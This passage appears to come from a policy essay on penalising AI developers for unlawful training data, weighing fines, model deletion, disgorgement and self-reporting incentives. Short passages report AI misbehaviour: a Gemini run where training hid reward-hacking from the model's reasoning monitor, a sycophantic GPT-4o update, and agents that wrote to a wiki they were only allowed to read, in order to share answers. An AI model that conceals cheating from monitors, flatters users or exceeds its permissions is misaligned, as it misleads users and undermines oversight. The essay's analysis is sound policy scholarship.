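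The YouTube case shows that the terms of a settlement can matter more than the money. YouTube had to identify videos made for children, and it stopped showing personalised advertising on them. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared about 5,000 leading American channels before and after the change. Children's channels produced 13% less content relative to other channels. The fine itself cannot have caused the drop, because the channels' owners paid none of the $170 million. They produced less because their advertising income fell.

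### What share prices show

Share prices can indicate how much a penalty hurts a company beyond the payment itself. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 companies that US authorities had pursued for misstating their accounts. The companies lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from all the legal penalties combined. Yet Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' market value fell by only about as much as their legal costs.

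One explanation is that false accounts harm investors, who then charge the company more for capital, while pollution mostly harms strangers. Copying strangers' photographs or books seems closer to pollution. If so, a developer's customers will not punish it for using unlawful training data, and most of the deterrence has to come from the fine.

Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% on the day in July 2019 when news broke that the FTC had approved the $5 billion settlement, adding about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the fine. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the share price already reflected most of it. The rise shows that investors had feared something worse, perhaps limits on how the company used data. Critics took the rise as evidence that the fine was trivial, but it does not show that Facebook would have behaved the same way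 if it had expected a $5 billion fine from the beginning.

### Data sourcing after the 2025 settlement

Since Anthropic settled, several AI companies have signed licences with owners of creative work. Universal Music reached a settlement and licensing deal with the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music did the same with Suno, a competitor of Udio, a month later. Both deals ended lawsuits against the developers that signed them, so they are not clear evidence that Anthropic's payment made other companies more careful.

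Licensing was also growing before the settlement. OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp in May 2024. Anthropic hired a former Google executive early that year to obtain books lawfully, and later bought and scanned millions of printed copies. The authors sued Anthropic that August. Anthropic may have feared a lawsuit when it made the hire, but it cannot have been reacting to a settlement that was more than a year away.

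Alsup's ruling makes comparison harder still, because it came less than three months before the settlement. He ruled that buying a book and training on it was lawful, but pirating one was not. A developer that switched to bought copies in late 2025 could have been responding to the ruling, the $1.5 billion settlement or both. Figures for spending on data before the ruling, between the ruling and the settlement, and afterwards could help separate the two effects, but developers rarely publish them.

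### Fines as a cost of doing business

Critics who call fines a cost of doing business can most easily point to Google's payment, which was 0.1 percent of a year's revenue.

But a company that pays a fine and carries on may have faced a fine that was too low, so its decision doesn't show that a larger fine would fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that unlawful data brings a company $1 billion in profit and that the chance of enforcement is 50%. A $170 million fine has an expected cost of $85 million, so the company goes ahead. It would stop only if the fine exceeded $2 billion, because only then would the expected cost exceed the profit.

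A fine's share of revenue is a poor measure of whether it was large enough. A fine of 0.1% of revenue can deter a violation that saves the company very little, while a fine of 9% can fail to deter a company that built its whole business on the violation.

Clearview's EU fines came to nearly half of its estimated value, a far larger share than any penalty Google or Meta faced. They failed because the authorities could not collect them, so doubling them would have made no difference.

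Courts may also resist very large sums. In approving Anthropic's settlement, the judge noted that a verdict of many billions of dollars would have been a risk even for the authors who sued, because courts have repeatedly warned that adding up fixed damages for each violation may produce totals so large that they are unconstitutional. A legislature that wants larger penalties to survive an appeal would do better to base them on evidence of harm or gain than to multiply a fixed sum by millions of people.

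## Keeping the remedy in proportion to the wrong

A regulator can base a fine on the harm a developer caused or on what the developer gained. The FTC's usual deletion order depends on neither, because it covers any model trained "in whole or in part" on unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend argues that such an order could be grossly disproportionate for a large model, and gives Shakespeare as an example. His complete works contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens. GPT-4's training data reportedly contained 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about one token in 11 million. If using his works, or even one 500-word blog post, had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, although the model could write software and translate documents just as well without that text.

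However, a source's share of the model's value can differ from its share of the tokens. *Position* cites research suggesting that a model's ability depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality text, such as professional journalism and edited books. If a news archive made up 0.1% of the training data but each of its tokens was worth 100 times as much as any other token, it would supply about 9% of the value. Even with the same weighting, Shakespeare's works would supply less than 0.001%.

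### What disgorgement would take

Supporters of deletion often defend it as a form of disgorgement, but disgorgement takes only the net profit attributable to the wrong. Wilf-Townsend explains that the claimant normally has to offer evidence for a reasonable estimate of that profit, and that the profit must not be too remote from the wrong. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), a studio had used a play in a film without permission. The Supreme Court approved an award of one-fifth of the film's net profits, because the actors and other contributors had earned the rest.

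The hypothetical laboratory from the earlier sections expects another $500 million in profit from its general-purpose model. If the archive it copied supplied 1% of the model's value, disgorgement would take $5 million from the laboratory. Deletion would cost it $333 million.

The difference between recovering profits and deleting a model may help the FTC in court. In *AMG*, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's power to seek injunctions doesn't let it recover past profits. Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC can still use that power to seek deletion, because deletion takes no money and prevents future use of the model. But if deletion is justified by the future harm it prevents, the FTC should have to show that the model would cause harm if it stayed in use.

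### How a small claim can win a large settlement

Suppose a writer finds that the laboratory trained its model on one of her blog posts, for which a licence would have cost $50. If she has a 2% chance of winning a deletion order, the laboratory's expected loss is about $6.7 million, and it would pay up to that much to settle her claim. If she could win only the licence fee, at the same odds, her claim would be worth $1 before legal costs.

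Lawyers call it holdup when a claimant uses the threat of a remedy, here model deletion, to demand a settlement larger than the harm justifies. Wilf-Townsend compares it to a tax on a developer's continued existence that anyone with a claim can impose. Settling with one writer does not protect the developer from claims by others, so thousands of small claims could together make a useful model not worth keeping. The FTC might decide not to seek deletion in such a case, but a private claimant has no reason to show restraint.

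The size of the problem depends on how likely courts are to order deletion for a trivial violation. If the writer had a one-in-a-million chance of getting such an order, the threat of deletion would be worth only $333. A clear rule against disproportionate deletion would therefore reduce settlements even in cases that never reach a judge.

### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend proposes a test for a judge who has already found that a developer broke the law and trained a model on the data involved. The judge first estimates roughly what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. A rough estimate is enough to show that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* contributes little to GPT-4, or that Cambridge Analytica's model owed most of its value to Facebook users' data. If the unlawful data supplied most of the value, deletion will usually be appropriate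 and the judge needs no further analysis.

If the data added little to the model, the judge considers how culpable the developer was. A developer that broke the law knowingly and repeatedly may still deserve to lose its model. Wilf-Townsend's example is the FTC's allegation that Amazon repeatedly discovered over several years that it had not deleted Alexa users' location data on request, and each time failed to fix the problem. A developer that relied in good faith on a supplier's assurances has a strong argument for keeping its model. A harsher penalty does the most good when the developer knows it may be breaking the law, because that developer can easily stop.

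The judge then compares the harm the claimant will suffer if the developer keeps the model with what the developer will lose by deleting it. Money can usually make up for past harm, so the case for deletion rests mainly on harm that will continue. Because the developer broke the law, the judge should refuse deletion only if the developer's loss would be much greater than the claimant's.

The judge also considers how deletion would affect other people. It might interrupt a hospital's work or protect thousands of people whose private details the model reveals. Finally, the judge asks whether a filter, further training, unlearning or a compulsory licence would deal with the harm at lower cost. These alternatives require a court to supervise technology it may not understand, so Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion may sometimes be preferable simply because it is easier to administer.

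### Buildings that cross a boundary

The comparison of hardships has a precedent in property law. If part of a building stands on a neighbour's land, the neighbour can normally have that part removed. But courts usually refuse to order removal if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the boundary. The builder pays for the strip of land instead, which amounts to a forced sale. In *Golden Press v. Rylands* (1951), a Colorado case about foundations that extended a few inches under a neighbour's land, the court said it "should not become a party to extortion".

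Wilf-Townsend sees a parallel between a builder who unknowingly crosses a boundary and a developer who unknowingly trained on a small and not especially valuable set of unlawful data, if retraining would be extremely expensive and the model will do the claimant little further harm. Such a developer would keep the model and pay for the data. A builder who knowingly crosses the boundary gets much less sympathy, so the parallel would not help a laboratory that copied an archive it knew it had to license.

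Unlike a building, a model quickly becomes cheaper to replace, so the judge should consider what the developer would lose on the date of the order.

A developer can also make each owner's share smaller by copying from more people. If it trains a model entirely on 1,000 unlawfully copied archives of equal value, each archive supplies only 0.1% of the model's value. Judged separately, none of the owners' claims would justify deletion, even though all the training data was copied unlawfully. Wilf-Townsend proposes combining small claims in a class action so that the court considers the owners' interests together.

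### The test applied to a small model and a large one

The table applies the test to the hypothetical start-up and laboratory. The start-up trained a face-recognition model on photographs it had no right to use, and the laboratory copied one news archive for its general-purpose model. Both knew they needed permission.

| Question | Start-up | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the model's value came from unlawful data? | Nearly all of $20 million | About 1% of $500 million |
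| How culpable was the developer? | It knew it had no permission | It knew it needed a licence |
| What would the developer lose from deletion? | $4.8 million | $333 million |
| What harm would continue? | The model still identifies faces using what it learned from the photographs | Little, if the model does not reproduce articles |
| Who else would deletion affect? | A few business customers | Many customers, who would lose $60 million |
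| Would a lesser remedy work? | Probably not, given the limits of unlearning | Yes: damages, a licence and a filter |
| Likely result | Delete the model | Keep the model and pay |

The result for the laboratory would change if the unlawful data were medical records that users could extract despite the filters. The data would still account for only a small part of the model's value, but the continuing harm could outweigh the laboratory's loss.

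The judge can also reduce that loss to $33 million by letting the laboratory sell the old model during the six-month rebuild. A deletion order that would be disproportionate if it took effect immediately might therefore be reasonable with a deadline, provided it is safe to let the harm continue until then.

The first question can lead to a poor result for a small model because it covers the developer's gain but not the harm. If the start-up's photographs caused only $100,000 of harm, deletion would cost the start-up 12 times the harm-based fine, yet the test would still allow it because nearly all of the model's value came from the photographs. A judge concerned with deterrence should compare the harm with the developer's loss in every case, even when the unlawful data supplied most of the value.

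### The difficulty of valuing data

Deletion is attractive partly because a regulator does not have to put a price on privacy or on a dataset. Reviewing Wilf-Townsend's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Margot Kaminski objects that his test brings this difficulty back. A judge who must decide how much of a model's value came from unlawful data faces much the same problem as one who must calculate a fine.

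The objection is strongest for models between the two extremes. A developer might take a lawful general-purpose model and fine-tune it on unlawful medical records. The resulting medical product could not exist without the records, which would be of little use without the general model. One established way to measure a dataset's contribution, the Shapley value, averages what the dataset adds to every possible combination of the others. With 20 datasets there are about a million combinations, and training a large model on each would be too expensive, so researchers use approximations.

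There is also more than one way to define the gain. If the alternative was to have no model, all of the start-up's $20 million depends on the photographs. But the start-up could have used lawful photographs for at least $1.3 million, in which case its main gain is the licence cost it avoided. *Position* favours measuring avoided costs, plus any commercial advantage from the violation.

Even a rough answer is enough to rule out deleting a model over one blog post. Under copyright law, an infringer has to show which of its profits came from something other than the infringement, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*. In harder cases, a court could put the same burden on developers, who know far more about their training data than claimants do.

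### The case for a blunt remedy

Some supporters of deletion consider its severity an advantage. Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, accept that critics have some reason to call deletion a "blunt hammer", but argue that it has to be blunt to overcome the incentive to collect as much data as possible. If a company could lose its entire AI business over bad data, it would check where its data came from. Tiffany Li, a law professor whom Wilf-Townsend cites, proposes making deletion a right in privacy law because a model keeps an "algorithmic shadow" of data that its developer has deleted. She also warns that deleting models could harm small companies and discourage innovation.

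The threat of deletion should make a developer more careful if care can realistically prevent a violation. That is plausible for the start-up, which used one collection of photographs, but much less so for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training set of 100 million documents contains about 100 unlawful ones, and a thorough audit would remove 90% of them. If the errors are independent, the audit lowers the chance that at least one unlawful document remains from practically 100% to 99.995%. If one such document is enough to require deletion, the audit barely reduces the risk of losing the model, so the developer has almost no reason to pay for it.

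Considering culpability restores developers' incentive to audit their data, because a developer that did so could expect to keep its model. Hutson and Winters acknowledge that a company could contaminate a model merely by failing to update its privacy policy. A judge applying Wilf-Townsend's test could treat that lapse differently from deliberate piracy.

*Position*, by Satoru Utsunomiya and colleagues, makes a different argument for strong remedies. It assumes that unlearning works perfectly, so that the altered model gives every answer with the same probability as a model never trained on the unlawful data. It argues that the developer would still be liable because the violation was complete once the developer copied the data, just as a thief who returns stolen property has still committed theft. The developer may also keep a head start over competitors that obtained their data lawfully.

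This is a good argument against letting developers escape liability by cleaning up their models, but it does not show that a court should order the models deleted. As *Position* acknowledges, a thief who returns the property may get a lighter punishment, and later fixes may reduce damages. A court can hold the developer liable for the original copying, charge it for the head start and still decide that destroying the model would do no further good.

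### Firms that did nothing wrong

The company that breaks the law often does not own the model. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the production of generative AI into eight stages, from creating the original works to adjusting a finished system. Different companies may collect the data, train the base model, fine-tune it and sell the final product, and one company's decision can create legal risks for the others.

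In a hypothetical case, a data broker earns $2 million by selling an unlawfully collected dataset to the laboratory, which has no reason to doubt its legality. Two hundred companies then build products on the laboratory's model. If a court orders the model deleted, the laboratory loses $333 million, the 200 companies have to rebuild or replace their products, and the broker keeps its $2 million. The laboratory could sue the broker, but the broker could not pay anything close to $333 million.

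Cases like this are central to Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. According to Kaminski's review, Lee accepts that deletion may be justified despite the burden on innocent companies if the offence is egregious or the potential harm very large, but she thinks many cases will not meet that standard.

Exempting every innocent buyer would give developers less reason to question a cheap dataset. A judge could instead ask whether the laboratory had made reasonable checks. If it had, the broker should pay, and the laboratory might owe only a licence fee. If it had not, the laboratory should face a penalty for its own carelessness, separate from whatever the broker owes.

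Christina Lee also distinguishes deleting a model because its developer obtained data unlawfully from deleting one because its use causes harm. She compares the second kind of deletion to a product recall, which can be justified even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong. Recalls range from warnings and repairs to stopping sales, and regulators can start with the mildest measure that protects the public. Her article gives the FTC's order against Rite Aid as an example of confusing the two grounds for deletion. The FTC accused Rite Aid of unfairly using another company's face-recognition system, but ordered it to delete models derived from the data involved, which did not necessarily include the system that had caused the harm.

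### Destruction under copyright law

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which such copies" may be reproduced. The New York Times relies on this section in asking for the destruction of OpenAI's models and training sets. Mukherjee and Chang list similar requests by Getty Images against Stability AI and by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI.

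Whether a model counts as such an article may depend on whether it can reproduce the works. Even if it does, the section permits destruction without requiring it, and Wilf-Townsend writes that courts apply the usual four-part test for a permanent injunction. The claimant has to show that:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money would not be adequate compensation;
- the balance of hardships favours an injunction;
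- an injunction would not be against the public interest.

The Times may struggle to show that money would be an inadequate remedy. Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, expects past offers to license news content to count against a claim of irreparable injury, since they put a price on the use. She also thinks complete destruction would usually go further than the infringement justifies. In her view, a court should erase only what it can causally link to the infringing material. The unlearning tests suggest that such selective erasure may not be technically possible. If it isn't, a court would have to choose between leaving some of the material's influence in the model and destroying much that is lawful.

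Roberts nonetheless thinks strong remedies are essential if developers keep exploiting weak ones, and suggests that the threat of destruction could push the two sides to agree on a licence. That could be a good outcome if the fee reflects what the articles are worth, but the same threat could let the rights holder demand more than that (holdup).

Roberts describes the Times's suit as still in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. OpenAI argues that its training is fair use. If that defence succeeded, there would be nothing to remedy.

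Mukherjee and Chang would reserve destruction for exceptional cases, such as when the infringement is wilful and continuing or when the developer cannot remove the infringing material's influence from the model. The second exception could cover almost every large model, because no existing method short of retraining reliably removes that influence. Whether destruction stayed rare would then depend mostly on the four-part test.

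Mukherjee and Chang also propose a rule for models trained on another model's output. Once a court finds that the original model's training infringed copyright, it would presume that models derived mainly from the original are tainted too, unless their developers can show a lawful origin or that the taint has been cured. This would make it harder to escape a deletion order by distilling the model first. The rule could also extend the order to companies that had no part in the infringement, though they would let courts adjust the remedy for innocent users.

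### A ban as long as the head start

A court can take away an unfair advantage without destroying the model. In trade-secret cases, courts sometimes bar a company that took a secret from using it for as long as the company would have needed to develop the product lawfully. Mukherjee and Chang suggest the same approach for AI models.

If negotiating a licence before training would have taken the laboratory three months, the ban could last three months. That would cost the laboratory $150 million in profit, because the model earns $50 million a month. Afterwards it could use the model again without spending $33 million on a rebuild, though it would still owe damages for the copying. But the ban is proportionate only if the archive brought the launch forward by three months. If the laboratory could have launched a slightly worse model on the same day without the archive, it gained almost no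 head start.

A ban also interrupts service to customers. The court could avoid that by letting the laboratory keep selling the model but making it hand over the profit from the head start. Like deletion, a ban has little effect once a successor is on sale, unless it also covers the successor.

### Constitutional limits on fines

A fine based on training cost could face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where the Eighth Amendment prohibits "excessive fines". This prohibition covers civil penalties that are at least partly punitive, and since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) it has clearly applied to state as well as federal fines. The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled whether it protects corporations, though Colorado's supreme court held in 2019 that it does.

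The leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a penalty based on the property involved in an offence. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in lawfully obtained cash without reporting it, and the government sought to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to the offence, for which the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000. The Court also rejected the idea that he had done about 30 times as much harm as a drug dealer who failed to report $12,000.

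Training cost resembles the cash in that case, because it measures the size of the asset rather than the seriousness of the violation. Suppose two developers each do $2 million of harm, but one spent $250 million on training and the other $2.5 billion. A fine of 10% of training cost would be $25 million for the first and $250 million for the second. The second could argue that its fine was 125 times the harm and that it had done nothing worse than the first.

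A constitutional challenge to such a fine might fail, because courts give legislatures considerable freedom to set penalties, and a low chance of enforcement can justify a fine well above the harm. The constitutional limit rules out only gross disproportion, so it would leave many badly calculated fines in place. A percentage cap, as in SB 1047, is safer than a mandatory percentage because the court can impose less when the harm is small. The EU's AI Act expressly requires its fines to be proportionate.

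The Eighth Amendment may protect developers less against deletion than against fines, even when deletion costs more. The Supreme Court has described the ban on excessive fines as a limit on payments to the government, "in cash or in kind", and the government receives nothing when a company destroys a model. Roberts argues that deletion should not be used as punishment in a civil case, because the defendant lacks the procedural protections of a criminal trial. But a developer that settles with the FTC, as most have, gives up the chance to have a court consider any of these limits.

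## Matching the penalty to careless data and careless objectives

A penalty falls on a company, but its employees choose the data and design the rewards, often years earlier. In a start-up, the founder may pick the dataset and also own much of the company, so the threat of a penalty gives the founder a reason to choose carefully. In a large laboratory, the choice may be made by a salaried researcher who loses nothing when the company is penalized.

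Sometimes the decision does reach a company's leaders. Documents unsealed in early 2025, in a lawsuit by authors against Meta, show that engineers were uneasy about downloading pirated books on company laptops. The question went to Meta's leadership, and the team got permission to use the books. The judge later ruled that training on them was fair use on the evidence before him, so Meta's leaders may have judged that risk correctly.

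For less senior staff, the terms of employment can matter more than the size of the fine. In an invented example, a research manager copies a dataset to launch a model on time and earns a $400,000 bonus. The company has a 25% chance of a penalty three years later, and she has a 70% chance of having left by then. Her expected loss is $30,000 if the company can take back bonuses only from current employees, and $100,000 if it can also take them back from people who have left. A regulator could also require a named executive to approve the list of training data before training starts.

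### How unlawful data comes to light

The table gives one case for each of the main ways in which outsiders learn what a developer trained on.

| Route | Case | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Press report | Clarifai's use of OkCupid photos | About 5 years after it received the photos |
| Evidence in a lawsuit | Anthropic's downloads of pirated books | 3 to 4 years after the downloads |
| Memorised text | New York Times articles in GPT-4 | 16 months after training ended |

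Press reports depend on a source who knows what happened and will talk. In Clarifai's case, the source was its founder, who told the New York Times in 2019 that the company had built a face database from OkCupid pictures. The FTC announced its settlement with OkCupid almost seven years later, so most of the delay came after the discovery.

A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over internal records, but someone must first have enough evidence to sue. The writers who sued Anthropic began with Books3, a collection already known to circulate among AI developers. The case then revealed that the company had downloaded millions more books from two other pirate libraries. A developer that has never been sued faces little risk of being exposed this way.

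Anyone with access to a model can test it for memorised text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. But the tested models had not memorised most books, so failing to extract a book is weak evidence that it was absent from the training data. A developer can also block long quotations with a filter, which stops the model from reproducing a publisher's articles but also hides the evidence that the developer copied them.

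Suppose that a violation has a 10% chance of reaching the press, a 10% chance of emerging in a lawsuit and a 5% chance of showing up in a test. If these chances are independent and every discovery leads to a penalty, the enforcement probability (q) is about 23%. Adding random inspections of training records, with an independent 20% chance of catching each violation, would raise q to about 38%. For $10 million of harm, the harm-based fine would fall from about $43 million to $26 million.

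The delay matters much more for deletion than for a fine. The invented laboratory replaces its model within ten months, after which deletion costs only $5 million. If discovery takes three years and q is 25%, the laboratory expects to lose $1.25 million from a deletion order, so it would rather copy a news archive than pay $6 million for a licence. A $40 million fine would cost it an expected $10 million, less some interest for the delay, so the licence would be cheaper.

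The threat of deletion can fail to deter a developer even when the order would come in time. The hypothetical start-up would have paid at least $1.3 million for lawful photographs. If it breaks the law instead, it faces a 25% chance of a deletion order that would cost it $4.8 million, an expected loss of $1.2 million. Breaking the law therefore saves it at least $100,000 on average. The threat deters the start-up only if the chance of an order is above 27%.

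### What careful sourcing costs

The simplest precaution is to record the source, date and licence of each dataset when collecting it, which takes little effort then but is hard to do later. Developers cannot trust the licence labels on public datasets without checking them. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted over 70% of the licences and had error rates above 50%.

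*Position* describes the EU's exception for text and data mining, which covers commercial developers only if they have lawful access to the material and its owner has not opted out in a form that software can read. A program that copies web pages can automatically check for the opt-out and save a record of it.

Licences are usually the largest cost, though a developer can avoid some of them by using material that is free to use. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. The models they trained on it, with seven billion weights each, performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing. Those Llama models date from 2023, so the result does not establish that open material would be enough for a leading model.

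Filtering data before training can be cheap. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used in training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. At that rate, filtering data for the laboratory's $200 million model would cost less than $2 million. If the data has a 20% chance of containing something unlawful that would do $10 million of harm, a perfect filter would prevent $2 million of expected harm.

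But O'Brien and colleagues were filtering by subject. An article copied without permission reads the same as a licensed one, so software that examines only the text cannot tell them apart. *Position* says that finding every protected item in a huge dataset before training is technically and economically unrealistic, but also that developers should be able to prove compliance before they train. A standard of care can satisfy both points if it requires developers to check each source and record the results, but not to guarantee that every document complies.

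### Why a careless objective is harder to penalise

A developer can break the law just by copying a pirated book. Rewarding a model for answers that users like is usually lawful, and whether it does harm depends on what the model learns and who uses it. So a regulator often has to wait for the harm and then decide whether the developer should have foreseen it.

The repair may also be cheap. As with unlearning, ordering a cheap repair gives a developer little reason to avoid the fault, unless a fine or lost customers add to the cost.

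It is not always obvious which stage of training needs repair. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most of the safety-relevant behaviour of Google's Gemini models seemed to come from pre-training combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample answers. They had expected reinforcement learning to account for more of it, and they warn that the finding may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini. Still, an order to redo reinforcement learning could leave the fault in place. It would be safer to specify the result and let the developer find the cause.

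### What developers have given up without an order

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 shows that a developer will give up recent post-training when it has an acceptable older version to sell. OpenAI kept the base model, so it wrote off only a small part of what GPT-4o had cost. It later said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when other tests looked good. But customer demand can also lead a developer to bring a model back. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, users protested the loss of the old model, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

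The October 2026 case from Google is weaker evidence of willingness to write off training. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts had accidentally also covered the reasoning it wrote before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google studied the effect in a small run that was "not part of any production model", so there was no product from that run to retrain or withdraw.

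The results matter more for detection, because a regulator that looked for a bad objective by reading the model's reasoning could miss it. Training had removed many of the signs from the reasoning while the behaviour continued. During the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

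OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of the three. The company dropped a planned product because of how the model behaved in tests, before the public had used it and without a legal order. But cancelling a release is much milder than deletion, since the developer keeps the weights and can train them further or use what it learned.

A developer deciding whether to release a model it has doubts about should ignore what it has already spent. For example, if a two-month delay to repair the model would cost $100 million in profit, the developer should wait when it expects an early release to cost more than that in lawsuits, lost customers and later repairs. This is true whether training cost $20 million or $2 billion.

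People do not always reason this way. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets at randomly assigned prices. People who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who got a discount. If managers behave similarly, a more expensive training run could make them more reluctant to abandon a faulty model. We cannot tell from the three cases whether this happens, because none includes the cost of the training that the company gave up, and companies rarely announce the faulty models they decide to release.

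### Attempts to reach design through the law

The FTC's case against Rite Aid concerned how the company used a model. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The 2024 order banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid also had to delete models and ask outside companies that had received the data to do the same, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*.

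Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition years before the order, so the ban could only keep it from starting again. The order did not bind the suppliers that had built the system, so it gave them no direct reason to test their next one for bias. Rite Aid could have demanded test results before it bought the system, and the threat of a ban gives other shops a reason to demand them, which puts some pressure on developers.

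Private lawsuits have targeted developers more directly. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of them. She argued that the app was a defectively designed product, and named the company's two founders as defendants. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That November, while the case was still undecided, Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, but publicity and pressure from legislators could also explain it. The company agreed to settle in January 2026.

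A court in New Mexico went furthest in making a company pay for how it designed its products. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains that the state sued Meta over its design conduct because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In August 2026, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for a fund to reduce the harm to young people, including $420 million for treatment (New Mexico Courts, 2026).

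The judge found that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling made the platforms very hard for many adolescents to stop using, and that recommendations could draw them into harmful loops. But he did not order any change to the recommendation algorithms. He wrote that the state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and would probably violate Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech. He was also reluctant to impose restrictions on Meta that its competitors would not face.

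The judge did restrict features less closely tied to content. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts by default, and limit combined use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month. It must also prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with these users. These duties last five years. Meta disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal, according to *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026).

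The fund shows that a court can estimate the harm from a design without knowing what the system cost to build. The judge started from an economist's estimate of the cost of prevention and treatment. He cut the period from 15 years to five, partly because a longer plan would pay for harm that did not yet exist, and reduced the total again because other social media companies shared the blame. With future harm limited in this way, the fund may not cover children who join later and are harmed by the unchanged algorithms. A charge that lasted as long as the harm would give Meta a stronger reason to change the algorithms voluntarily.

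The judge's objection to vague requests also suggests how to write a retraining order. In the earlier example, a model agreed with a user's false belief 40% of the time before reinforcement learning and 64% afterwards. An order could require the developer to bring the rate back to 40% by a set date, measured on questions the developer has not seen, since it could otherwise train the model to pass the test and change little else.

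### What a large penalty does to the search for faults

After training, a developer can look for faults that nobody else has noticed. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) explains why a heavier penalty can discourage such a search. A company that investigates itself may prevent some wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence that raises its chance of being punished.

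Suppose it would cost the laboratory $500,000 to search its training data, and there is a 20% chance that the data contains something unlawful. If the laboratory does not search, it faces a 5% chance of deletion, an expected loss of about $17 million. If it searches and has to report what it finds, its expected loss rises to about $67 million. So it will not search, even though finding the unlawful data early might have reduced the harm from $10 million to $5 million.

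A lower penalty for reporting can correct this. If the laboratory faces a $40 million fine for a fault the regulator discovers, but pays only for the harm done when it reports one itself, its choice looks like this:

| Choice | Search cost | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not search | None | 20% × 25% × $40 million = $2 million | $2 million |
| Search and report | $500,000 | 20% × $5 million = $1 million | $1.5 million |

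The search costs $500,000 and prevents $1 million of expected harm, so society gains $500,000, and the laboratory saves the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add that when offenders report themselves, the authorities save the cost of finding them, and that deterrence need not weaken if the reduced penalty equals what an offender would otherwise expect to pay.

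The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the part of a penalty that reflects a violation's seriousness if a company finds the violation through a regular audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still take back what the company saved by breaking the rules. A similar policy for AI could let the developer keep its model but charge it for the licence it avoided buying.

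A developer that already knows of a fault may be tempted to destroy records of where its data came from. If that cut the chance of enforcement from 25% to 12.5%, it would reduce the developer's expected loss by about $42 million if the penalty is deleting the model, but by $5 million if the penalty is a $40 million fine. Doubling the fine for developers that hide evidence would remove the $5 million gain. A regulator could also presume that a developer without records had been careless.

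Even when they face no large penalty, companies do not always publicise faults they have dealt with. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how outside researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were only supposed to read the internet, but they had found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers. The researchers believe OpenAI had noticed and intervened, because the activity dropped sharply. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases.

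The law can require reports, but the penalty for not reporting has to be large enough to make developers comply. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and caps fines at $1 million per violation. That fine alone would not persuade a developer to report if it expected the report to cost it $333 million.

### Checks before the expensive run

The best time for a regulator to check a dataset is before pre-training, when the developer has the least to lose from answering honestly. Dropping the dataset then costs only as much as finding another, whereas replacing the model after pre-training could cost the developer $333 million.

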